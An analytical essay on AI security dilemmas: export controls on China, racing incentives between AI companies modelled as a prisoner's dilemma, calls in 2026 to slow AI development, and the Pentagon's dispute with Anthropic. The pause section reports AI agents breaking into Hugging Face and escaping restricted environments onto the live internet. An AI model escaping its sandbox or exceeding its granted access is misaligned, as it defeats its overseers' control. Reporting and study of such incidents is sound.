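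A foreign official could reasonably infer that a general-purpose model can do some of a skilled attacker's work, and that the government whose companies make it could probably obtain a version with fewer restrictions than the public one. The official could not infer that this government had asked for the capability. Success in a simulation also would not show that the model could defeat a real ministry's network, where people may notice the intrusion and respond. The result reduces the uncertainty about power that Meserole described, but leaves officials about as uncertain as before about how that power would be used.

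A government that tests a model and publishes such a result gives other governments less reason to imagine something worse, and a rival that can buy access to the model can run its own tests. But the report also confirms that the capability exists, so an official who had dismissed AI hacking as marketing would have to take it seriously.

This does not necessarily favour attackers, since defenders can use the same model to find weaknesses in their own networks. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks in which both sides increase their investment. In both cases, the increases favour the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

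A toy example shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same chance of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
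| 99% | 9% |

AI that makes both attackers and defenders better at finding vulnerabilities could make networks much less safe for a while and much safer later. Attackers rarely find any when both sides search badly, and if both become very good at it, the defender will already have found nearly everything the attacker finds.

The hopeful end of the table depends on defenders repairing every flaw they find. If they repair only 80 per cent, the attacker's chance at the 99 per cent level rises from 9 per cent to about 90 per cent. Many organisations are slow to update their software, so I expect the dangerous middle period to last longer than the simple version implies.

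A rival can't tell whether the model's purpose is civilian or military, or whether a military programme that searches for flaws is for attack or defence. For some years, it may also have reason to think that offence has the advantage. At least for networks, this is the combination that Jervis calls doubly dangerous.

### Which countries' companies cause alarm

Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, argues that a government's alarm about a technology depends on which country has it as well as on the technology itself. Kot points out that Washington worries much less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than about China's technological rise. Kot credits Johnson with recognizing how dual-use AI feeds mutual suspicion but considers his account too focused on the technology.

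Two features of a country matter most in Kot's account. The first is how closely its civilian and military industries work together, because close links make a civilian advance more likely to reach the armed forces. The second is how far private companies must serve the state's aims. If the state can readily press a company into military work, the company's private status will do little to reassure foreign officials.

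Kot tests this on American export policy towards China since 1950. During the Korean War the United States imposed a complete embargo, assuming that anything China gained through trade would eventually help its military. In the 1980s Washington wanted China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and even sold it some military equipment, so it hardly mattered which buyers were civilian. The distinction became important after 1989, when the United States banned arms sales following the Tiananmen crackdown but its companies still wanted the Chinese market. Chinese state firms were also gaining more commercial independence, so it was believable that officials could separate civilian customers from military ones.

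American export rules came to depend on the distinction between civilian and military buyers. Under a system introduced in 1996, American firms could sell computers to China without a licence up to a limit on computing power, and the limit for civilian buyers was more than three times the limit for military buyers. In 2020 the United States exported about $22.6 billion of controlled dual-use technology to China, nearly 98 per cent of it without a licence.

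Under Xi Jinping, China explicitly aimed to bring civilian technology into military modernisation, and American officials lost confidence in the distinction between civilian and military technology. Kot measures this change using the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

| Reason for listing a Chinese organisation | May 2019 | March 2025 |
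|---|---|---|
| Military use in China | 132 | 712 |
| Passing goods to Russia | 2 | 132 |
| Passing goods elsewhere | 48 | 139 |
| Human rights | 0 | 76 |

Military use accounts for about two thirds of the growth. Naming organisations one at a time was also unreliable, because a listed firm's activities could resume under another name. In October 2022, Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to any buyer in China. In this last step of the chain, Washington responded more by restricting its rival than by arming itself.

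The timing fits Kot's theory, but it also fits a simpler one, that growing hostility could have led American officials both to tighten export controls and to suspect Chinese companies of military ties. Kot raises this objection but cannot rule it out with a single case. The Entity List is also an imperfect record of what officials believed. The government said it listed Huawei in 2019 mainly for breaching sanctions on Iran, and trade negotiations also influenced the decision. Xiaomi, a phone maker, sued and was removed from a separate list of Chinese military companies, so even the officials responsible may have found some of these links hard to prove in public.

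In this case, Kot found that American alarm grew as Beijing seemed to gain control over its companies, and was lower in the years when those companies looked independent. This seems to count against Johnson's claim, as Shaw paraphrased it, that market forces beyond the control of states drive the dilemma. A company that answers to nobody may also be frightening, but the history of these export controls shows much more fear of companies that answer to a rival government.

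Loose control over American companies does not necessarily reassure Beijing. Kot did not study Chinese perceptions and regards this as a weakness. The thesis cites research that finds American civilian and defence industries are more closely blended than China's, and reports that Chinese strategists have treated the American system as both a threat and a model since the late 1990s. Marxist theory also gives Chinese officials little reason to believe that business and the state are ever really separate.

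### The fear of a decisive lead

The argument so far holds even if the rival doesn't think AI could decide a war. A modest military benefit might justify export controls or some extra spending. In the more alarming version of the argument, whoever builds a sufficiently advanced system first will be able to dominate everyone else, so waiting for better evidence would be a fatal mistake.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines what would follow if artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all intellectual tasks, brought a decisive military advantage. The paper takes this premise from advocates of an American race and doesn't argue for it. According to the paper, a decisive advantage would require a sudden leap, since rivals could match a gradual advance with projects of their own. The advance would also have to defeat a nuclear power's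 ability to retaliate. If rivals could see early on where the leading state's project was heading, they might attack the data centres or chip factories before it finished.

The condition about nuclear weapons is the hardest to meet. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not allow a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear state. He reasons that an attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off outside networks. Fearon is more worried that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

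*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives a reason for less confidence in Fearon's argument. In its scenario, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would otherwise have made in a century, within the service life of missile submarines that the United States is now planning. This is not a forecast, and OpenAI, which sells AI, has some interest in people thinking AI important. But the scenario shows that Fearon's argument assumes the defender's countermeasures keep pace. They may well do so if both sides have the faster research, but the outcome is harder to predict if only one does.

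The OpenAI paper treats the possibility of a decisive advantage as an unresolved technical question. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures, none of whom expressed confidence that they could predict the outcome. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, thought the effect on armed forces would depend mainly on how well they absorbed the technology. The need to absorb it would slow any lead and give rivals time to respond, though they might not realize they had that time.

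Karl Mueller's contribution to the RAND collection explains why a doubtful threat can still be dangerous. Stability depends on what leaders believe, so a government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may attack first. Mueller describes three general ways to prevent such an attack: making it unlikely to succeed, threatening retaliation, and giving the other side reasons to prefer peace. Threatening retaliation is a weak way to prevent sabotage or cyberattacks when nobody can identify the attacker.

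Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether speed makes this better or worse. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is, and that a faster, more open race might shorten it. Brundage expects competition to make companies and governments neglect safety and security, and sees this already happening in the commercial market. The main question is whether a fast race would also be an open one. Companies reveal a lot when they launch products, but they have strong reasons to hide how they built them. A government that believed it was near a decisive lead would have even stronger reasons for secrecy, so the openness Kreps recommends seems least likely at the point when it would matter most.

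### Telling a superintelligence project from a business

Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give, but they make an exception for superintelligence. They argue that a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy, which is the combination most favourable to arms control. The project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can detect during construction. A state could limit what inspectors learned by keeping its training computers separate from those its armed forces use. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into chips could supply further evidence.

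This works quite well for a government project on a separate site, the kind that "Manhattan" in their title suggests, but much less well when companies build the frontier models. A satellite can show that a data centre is enormous and uses a great deal of electricity, but not whether its computers are training next year's commercial assistant or something intended to dominate other countries. The company might not see these as different projects. Comparing superintelligence with "most" civilian AI makes the problem look easier than it is, because the relevant comparison is with the few civilian projects at the frontier.

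Their claim about integration has a similar weakness. Although nobody has built the system, the models that would lead to it are already part of the economy. Pruet and colleagues estimate that roughly one person in ten worldwide uses large AI models. Inspectors at a frontier company would see its most valuable trade secrets, and the company might also supply the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman also note that verification would become harder if developers learned to train models across many sites or with far less computing power.

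The proposal could still work if states limited the size of all training projects, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would then need to measure computing power but not judge intentions. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 similarly limited tonnage, but they left merchant shipping alone, whereas a limit on training would directly restrict commercial products. The difficulty would become persuading governments and companies to give up some civilian projects.

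In the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe suggest creating the missing distinction between military and civilian AI through an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree to make military systems recognisable through watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety procedures. Companies might join to charge governments more or to keep access to valuable markets. But a separate military version costs money, and much of a foundation model's appeal to companies and armies is that the same model can serve both civilian and military uses.

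## How market competition sets the pace of AI development

Shaw, paraphrasing Johnson, blamed the AI security dilemma partly on market forces, saying that companies lead innovation in AI and that profit motivates them. The evidence that they lead is strong. Their motives are harder to judge, because in 2026 some of them spent more cash than they took in, and the heads of several called for a slowdown.

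### Who pays for AI

In January 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were planning at least $640 billion of capital spending for the year. By the end of October, they were planning $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion between July and September, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

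The Pentagon requested about $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year, mostly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. The four companies planned to spend more than fifty times as much.

The two figures measure different things. The companies' figure is capital spending, which pays for buildings, power supplies and cooling as well as chips, and much of it serves ordinary cloud customers. Amazon's total includes warehouses. The figure leaves out salaries and all spending by Chinese firms, and it counts OpenAI and Anthropic only through the data centres they rent. The Pentagon's figure leaves out secret programmes and any AI inside larger weapons projects, and it is a budget request, which Congress can change. Even if the true military sum were several times larger, the companies would still be spending far more. But the gap mostly shows who owns the computers, and a country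 could own most of the world's computers without having the most useful military AI.

American companies overtook the federal government in research spending long before the AI boom. According to the National Science Foundation, the government paid for about two thirds of American research and development in the mid-1960s and a little under a fifth in 2022. Its share fell mainly because companies now spend much more. Adjusted for inflation, the government spends more on research than it did in the 1960s, and it still pays for about two fifths of basic research. These figures cover everything from vaccines to car design, so they are only background to who leads in AI.

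CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) compares AI with nuclear energy. European academics supplied the early ideas for nuclear energy, the US government built the bomb, and a 1954 law then allowed private power stations. Companies took the lead in AI while people were still discovering what the technology could do and how it might go wrong.

The Pentagon has had to adjust to being one customer among many. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. Bowne advised the Pentagon on how to attract these firms better, which suggests that it cannot tell them what to build.

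Google, Meta and Amazon are betting on much larger profits in the future, and they probably also fear that a rival will take the business they already have. Between July and September 2025, they had a combined $36.4 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment. In the same months of 2026, the figure was negative $45.2 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of *Financial Times* reporting. Companies that cared only about this year's profit would not spend like this. The leading AI developers also have debts and valuations to justify, a worry raised in the blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026).

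### A game between two companies

Fear of a rival can keep a company moving fast even when it would prefer to slow down. Suppose two companies each choose whether to develop their next model carefully or quickly. The numbers, which are invented for illustration, show what one company earns.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 5 | 1 |
| **Fast** | 7 | 3 |
| **Fast, with a penalty of 3** | 4 | 0 |
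| **Careful, losing 1.5 to a foreign competitor** | 3.5 | −0.5 |

Without a penalty, a company earns 2 more by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore go fast and earn 3 each, although they would earn 5 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither company can solve it by convincing the other of its good intentions.

A penalty of more than 2 for moving fast reverses the result. With a penalty of 3, if its rival is careful, a company earns 5 by being careful and 4 by moving fast. If its rival is fast, it earns 1 by being careful and nothing by moving fast. The regulator must also catch enough offenders. If it catches only 60 per cent of fast companies, a penalty of 3 lowers their earnings by 1.8 on average, which is less than the 2 needed, so moving fast is again the better choice.

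A careful company loses more when it has a foreign competitor that isn't subject to the penalty. Suppose the competitor takes 1.5 from any careful company, because some customers want the newest model wherever it comes from. The penalty must now exceed 3.5 to keep companies careful. A penalty of 3 no longer works, so both domestic companies go fast, pay it and are left with nothing. They would probably complain to their government.

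Two companies that expect to compete for years might restrain themselves without a regulator. Suppose each promises to be careful until the other cheats, and to go fast from then on. A company that cheats gains 2 now but loses 2 in every later round, earning 3 instead of 5. It gains nothing overall if all the later rounds together matter to it at least as much as the present one. The arrangement works only if each company can see what the other is doing. It fails if a company believes the present round will decide the whole contest, as one might if it expects AI to start building its own successors soon.

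The market can also reward care, and a reward above 2 works as well as a penalty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is very real but thinks the Race to the Top can counteract it. Amodei is describing his own recruitment pitch, so his account needs some outside support.

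CNAS expects businesses and governments to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often cannot judge how safe a product is and do not bear all the harm it may cause. A developer that sells mostly to banks might therefore earn more by being careful. This incentive is weakest when a company uses a model internally, since no customer sees it and the government may not either. This gap is serious because companies use their most advanced models internally to help develop the next ones.

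Small leads increase the pressure because a company could lose first place by delaying a single model. Amodei has written that a few months at most usually separate the leading American developers, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI.

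Chinese AI developers may depend more on their American competitors than the game assumes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six to seven months behind American developers, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They train on the output of American models, copy methods that have already worked and sometimes obtain smuggled chips. If American companies held back each new model for longer, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and the gap might stay about the same. Restricting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates concern a policy nobody has tried, but if they are roughly right, fear of China justifies less haste than companies and governments often suppose.

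### Valuations as signs of capability

Investors may also extend the commercial race to states. Spencer Clark argues in MJPS, a student journal of political science at McGill University, that venture capital now creates security dilemmas before any real capability exists. In his account, companies exaggerate what they can do to attract money, and their valuations rise. Rival governments then treat the excitement as evidence of capability and fund their own programmes. Clark gives the example of Shield AI's X-BAT, a fighter aircraft that the company unveiled after 18 months of development, before it had flown. The company does not expect it to be deployable before 2028.

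Clark does not identify a government that reacted to a company's valuation, though governments do react to weapons that may never work, and a company risks little by overselling one. His main example of a state's response is Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of autonomous weapons quickly. But he says Replicator was a response to the rapid expansion of China's armed forces, which American officials could see without looking at share prices.

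Valuations would also be a poor guide for any official who used them. The big technology companies lost nearly $900 billion of combined market value after reporting their results in October 2026, according to Finance.ua. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $500 billion, partly because its search business was slowing. Yet Google released four frontier Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), though this is a repost and so fairly weak evidence. An official who watched only the share price would have concluded that Google was falling behind in AI. Spending on data centres is probably a better signal, because it is expensive to fake and the buildings are visible in satellite images.

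### The calls for a slower pace

In 2026, many people at AI companies said their companies were moving too fast. If market pressure is as strong as the game implies, they should have found it hard to act on that concern.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development deliberately. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, although the letter was widely read that way and Deseret News (2026) described it in similar terms. By August the letter had 1,376 signatories, at least a quarter of them anonymous, some of whom may have feared for their jobs.

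OpenAI had already halted some training that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. It proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Second, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together. Third, the United States would seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. A company can take only the first step on its own, and Anthropic committed to it immediately.

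Altman agreed the same day and promised similar access for evaluators, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right, as Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reported. Google's leaders agreed too, according to Martin in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations. All four companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Meta was not one of the four, although its head of AI, Alexandr Wang, has said that people must not hand society over to AI. President Trump was sceptical, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, saw no need for a slowdown. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese-language overview of the debate, reports the remarks by Wang, Trump and Huang.

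These endorsements are weak evidence by themselves, because a company that meant to go fast would also have agreed that everyone should be careful. The promise about evaluators is more useful. In the game, companies can restrain themselves without a regulator only if each can see what the other is doing, and outside evaluators with an employee's access could make that possible. Amodei says Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

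Martin thought an actual slowdown was unlikely. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after the essay. But Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing, which would be a real concession if he kept to it.

### Who slowed down, and what it cost

OpenAI and Anthropic each held something back during the year.

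| Company | What it held back | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Release of its Mythos model | February to June | The model had found dangerous numbers of software flaws |
| **OpenAI** | Some training of its latest models, as it announced in August | Two weeks | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| **OpenAI** | Training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | A research model had reached the internet |
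| **Anthropic** | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Stricter standards for security and alignment |

OpenAI's pauses resembled a factory stopping its production line after an accident. In August it also moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). During the autumn pause it set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in the software and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws before it resumed, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In October two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had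 not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company has good commercial reasons to fix such problems, and rivals had little to gain or lose from an 11-day stop.

Anthropic's delay of pretraining is better evidence of restraint, because the company said that no incident had caused it. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of building a model, when it acquires its basic abilities. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said that Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment were not good enough by January. According to UA.News, the company had already moved dozens of staff from improving capabilities to safety work, with more than 100 to follow. It also barred any newly trained frontier model from research on more capable successors for 14 days. Smaller-scale research continued, which would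 make up some of the lost time.

Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* questions how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened. Nobody else had seen the original date, and Anthropic alone will decide when it is ready. But the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the blogger believes that Anthropic delayed something but doubts that it gave up much. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. By the end of November, it had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

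Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, WPXI reported. The rise does not prove that investors liked the delay, because an index provider was adding the shares to its indexes at the close, which obliges some funds to buy them. But some investors may have had reason to like it. The journalist Reed Albergotti, cited by UA.News, argues that slower development would help AI companies' finances because each more capable model costs so much more than the last. How much the delay hurts Anthropic may only become clear if a rival overtakes it in the meantime, or if the delay continues well past January.

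The six-week delay is also short relative to Anthropic's pace of progress. METR spent August to October inside the company and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in about 92 weeks at the earlier pace, even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks.

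Since October, OpenAI has resumed training, Google has apparently released one model after another, and Anthropic has delayed a training run while selling new products. On the day of Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, but they gave no threshold, date or means of enforcement. This is more or less what the game predicts. Google's managers may instead have judged the risks to be lower, and a company can release models quickly while training them carefully. Anthropic's behaviour fits the game less well, because the company gave up some time without any promise that its rivals would do the same. But it gave up little time, and Amodei argues that only a law can secure wide compliance. He wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its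 successor.

An American law would still not bind foreign competitors. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. This concern makes it difficult to separate the commercial race from the political one.

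### The government's part in the market

States did much to create the market that they now supposedly cannot control. Bego (2026) points out in the Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* that Silicon Valley grew out of defence contracts, and that Cold War military money paid for early work on semiconductors, GPS and the internet. The US government still supports the industry. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for semiconductor manufacturing, public research grants help train the people AI companies hire, and federal agencies buy AI products.

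A government that created an industry cannot necessarily direct it decades later. Private investment has also overtaken government funding. The $39 billion in subsidies is spread over several years, as are the contracts worth up to $10 billion held by Palantir, a data company that sells heavily to the US military. The four largest investors planned to spend more than $720 billion in 2026 alone. If Washington withdrew its subsidies and contracts, some firms would suffer badly, but the largest could probably carry on.

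AI companies can replace government money more easily than government permission. Data centres need land, electricity and approval, and some state and local governments already oppose new ones. CNAS recommends attaching basic safety and security conditions to these approvals, and using liability law, insurance and public purchasing to make care more profitable. In the game, each of these measures would lower the reward for speed or raise the reward for care, without requiring federal officials to decide what the next model should do. CNAS also warns that a government could lose this influence if one AI company became too big to fail. However, it warns that having many developers would make it harder to control access to powerful models and agree on safety practices.

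Rivalry between states may also be keeping the commercial race going. Bego expects that if investors lose confidence in AI, geopolitical competition will pressure governments to keep the market from collapsing. AI companies are already seeking government contracts and presenting their work as a service to national goals. A firm that expects the state to rescue it can spend more recklessly than one that doesn't. Fear between states would then be driving the market, the reverse of Shaw's sentence, in which market forces drive the dilemma between states. Bego's forecast is untested because the slump it depends on has not happened.

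Some of the pressure to develop AI quickly also comes from competition law, which Congress could change. Two companies in the game would need no penalty to escape the race if they could sign a binding agreement to be careful, but such an agreement between competitors might count as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to UA.News. Amodei wrote in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. An exemption would carry risks, because companies allowed to agree on how fast to develop AI could also find ways to agree on prices or keep out newcomers.

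## How far Washington can direct its AI companies

A government can ban an AI company's product, refuse to buy it, order the company to supply it, or hire people to build a substitute. The United States is a hard test of the claim that states lack positive control over AI, because it has the leading companies and a large security establishment with decades of experience managing contractors. In 2026 the Trump administration blacklisted one of these companies, forced two of its models off the market for 19 days, and then signed a voluntary safety accord with it.

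### Why control can cost expertise

*The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) offers the fullest theory of how a government manages companies that know more than it does. Under its definition, a government has control when companies do not give it half-hearted work and do not develop or use security technology in ways it opposes, such as passing the technology to a rival state. This is broader than positive control, since a government could prevent many unwelcome uses by forbidding them.

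Companies are useful to the state because their engineers know things that officials don't, but this also makes it hard for officials to supervise them. Stricter supervision brings the work closer to what the state wants but tends to make it worse. Companies may avoid government business, and those that accept it may come to resemble traditional defence contractors, which innovate for a single customer. Johansen and Kruck call this the competence-control trade-off, and they think no government can maximise both competence and control.

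One framework distinguishes four modes of government control, based on whether a government gives orders or offers incentives, and whether it uses its own staff and laboratories or regulates those of others. The choice depends on how fast the technology is changing and how intense the government's rivalry with other states is.

| | Moderate geopolitical competition | Strong geopolitical competition |
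|---|---|---|
| **Moderate technological change** | Collaborative capacity-building: the state pools its money and staff with those of companies | Centralised capacity-building: the state builds its own expertise so that it can do without companies |
| **Strong technological change** | Soft regulation: voluntary guidelines and flexible contracts, with no enforcement | Hard regulation: companies do the work under binding rules, with monitoring and penalties |

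When technology moves quickly, officials cannot keep up by themselves and have good reason to leave companies alone. When a foreign rival looks threatening, they become less willing to tolerate companies with their own priorities, especially companies that might sell to the rival. When both pressures are strong, the government needs the companies too much to replace them and worries too much to leave them alone, so it binds them with rules. Johansen and Kruck expect each of these approaches to disappoint somebody, so they predict repeated reforms with conflicting aims.

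### Autonomous weapons since the 1990s

Johansen and Kruck test the theory on American policy towards autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further human involvement once activated. They measure technological change mainly by patents and the computing power used to train AI models. To gauge geopolitical competition, they compare American and Chinese military spending and look at how American officials described China.

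| Period | Technology | Rivalry with China | Main mode of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1990s** | Research was recovering from an "AI winter" of stagnation and funding cuts | The US military budget was about 13 times China's | Collaborative capacity-building |
| **2000s to mid-2010s** | Yearly AI patents almost tripled between 2000 and 2010 | Officials saw China mainly as an economic competitor | Soft regulation |
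| **Mid to late 2010s** | Patenting levelled off and dipped around 2016 | The US budget fell from about 7 times China's in 2010 to 3.7 times in 2015 | Centralised capacity-building |
| **Early 2020s** | AI patents rose 62.7 per cent from 2021 to 2022 | Officials described China as an immediate threat to domestic security | Hard regulation |

In the 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, worked with universities and companies on AI that had little commercial market. The results were mixed. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative ended in 1993 without achieving the general machine intelligence it had aimed for, and the Pentagon later abandoned an attempt to build a cheap autonomous weapon that could circle over a battlefield looking for targets.

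During the 2000s the American drone fleet grew forty-fold in eight years, and the Pentagon wanted to make use of private inventors. DARPA's Grand Challenges, a series of prize races for driverless vehicles, showed that machines could steer themselves across difficult ground. But within a few years car makers and technology companies dominated the field DARPA had started. The Army's Future Combat Systems programme, which was supposed to link crewed and uncrewed vehicles, depended so heavily on Boeing that Pentagon leaders had trouble overseeing it. The Army eventually cancelled the programme.

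Officials then tried to bring expertise inside the government. One programme, the Third Offset Strategy, gave most of its new research money to the Pentagon's own agencies, and in 2018 the Pentagon set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. But companies were better at attracting talented people, and the Pentagon kept changing its plans. The Navy, for example, planned a strike drone, reduced its combat role several times after suppliers had invested, and ended up with a drone that refuels other aircraft.

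In the early 2020s the US government spent much more on AI contractors and attached more conditions to the money. The Pentagon drew up a list of approved drones and components, required more testing, and had to stop buying drones from adversary countries. Washington also restricted exports of advanced chips, over the objections of American chip makers.

Johansen and Kruck reject three other explanations for these shifts. New policy fields are easy to reorganise, but that would not explain why each reform reacted against the one before it. Party politics explains the shifts poorly, because George W. Bush's light regulation continued under Barack Obama, while centralisation began under Obama and peaked during Donald Trump's first term. The government was also not protecting a struggling industry, since American companies stayed ahead throughout and the export controls reduced sales for some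 of them.

The answer on party politics is fairly convincing for the years it covers. The classification of the late 2010s is weaker. In 2016 a Google program beat one of the world's best Go players, and in 2017 Google researchers published the design that today's language models use, so slower patenting is an odd reason to call technological change moderate in those years. If change was strong, the theory predicts hard regulation for that period, and the Pentagon's attempt to build its own expertise counts against the theory. With only four periods, all from one country, a single misclassification matters a good deal. Weapons are also an easier case for the state than frontier models, because armed forces are the main customers for weapons.

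### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By 2026 technological change and rivalry with China were both strong, so the theory predicts hard regulation. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic comes closest to what the theory predicts.

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks, where analysts used them for intelligence work and simulations. The contracts ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

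In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. Officials reportedly also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Cannot In Good Conscience Accede To Their Request'*.

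Amodei refused on 26 February. He argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to run weapons without a human in charge, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in using AI for either purpose, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the dispute was mostly over who decides how the military may use the company's AI.

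*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank close to Trump that supports the Pentagon, complains that a supplier on which military missions depend was reserving control over lawful military uses. A commander does not want to discover during an operation that the software's maker objects to the mission. Anthropic answered that operational decisions belong to the armed forces and that its exceptions covered only two broad kinds of use.

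On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some agencies six months to phase them out. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that officials normally apply to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The administration also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

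OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon soon after Anthropic's talks failed. By May, eight leading AI companies had agreed to let the Pentagon use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

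| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose interference counts as a risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
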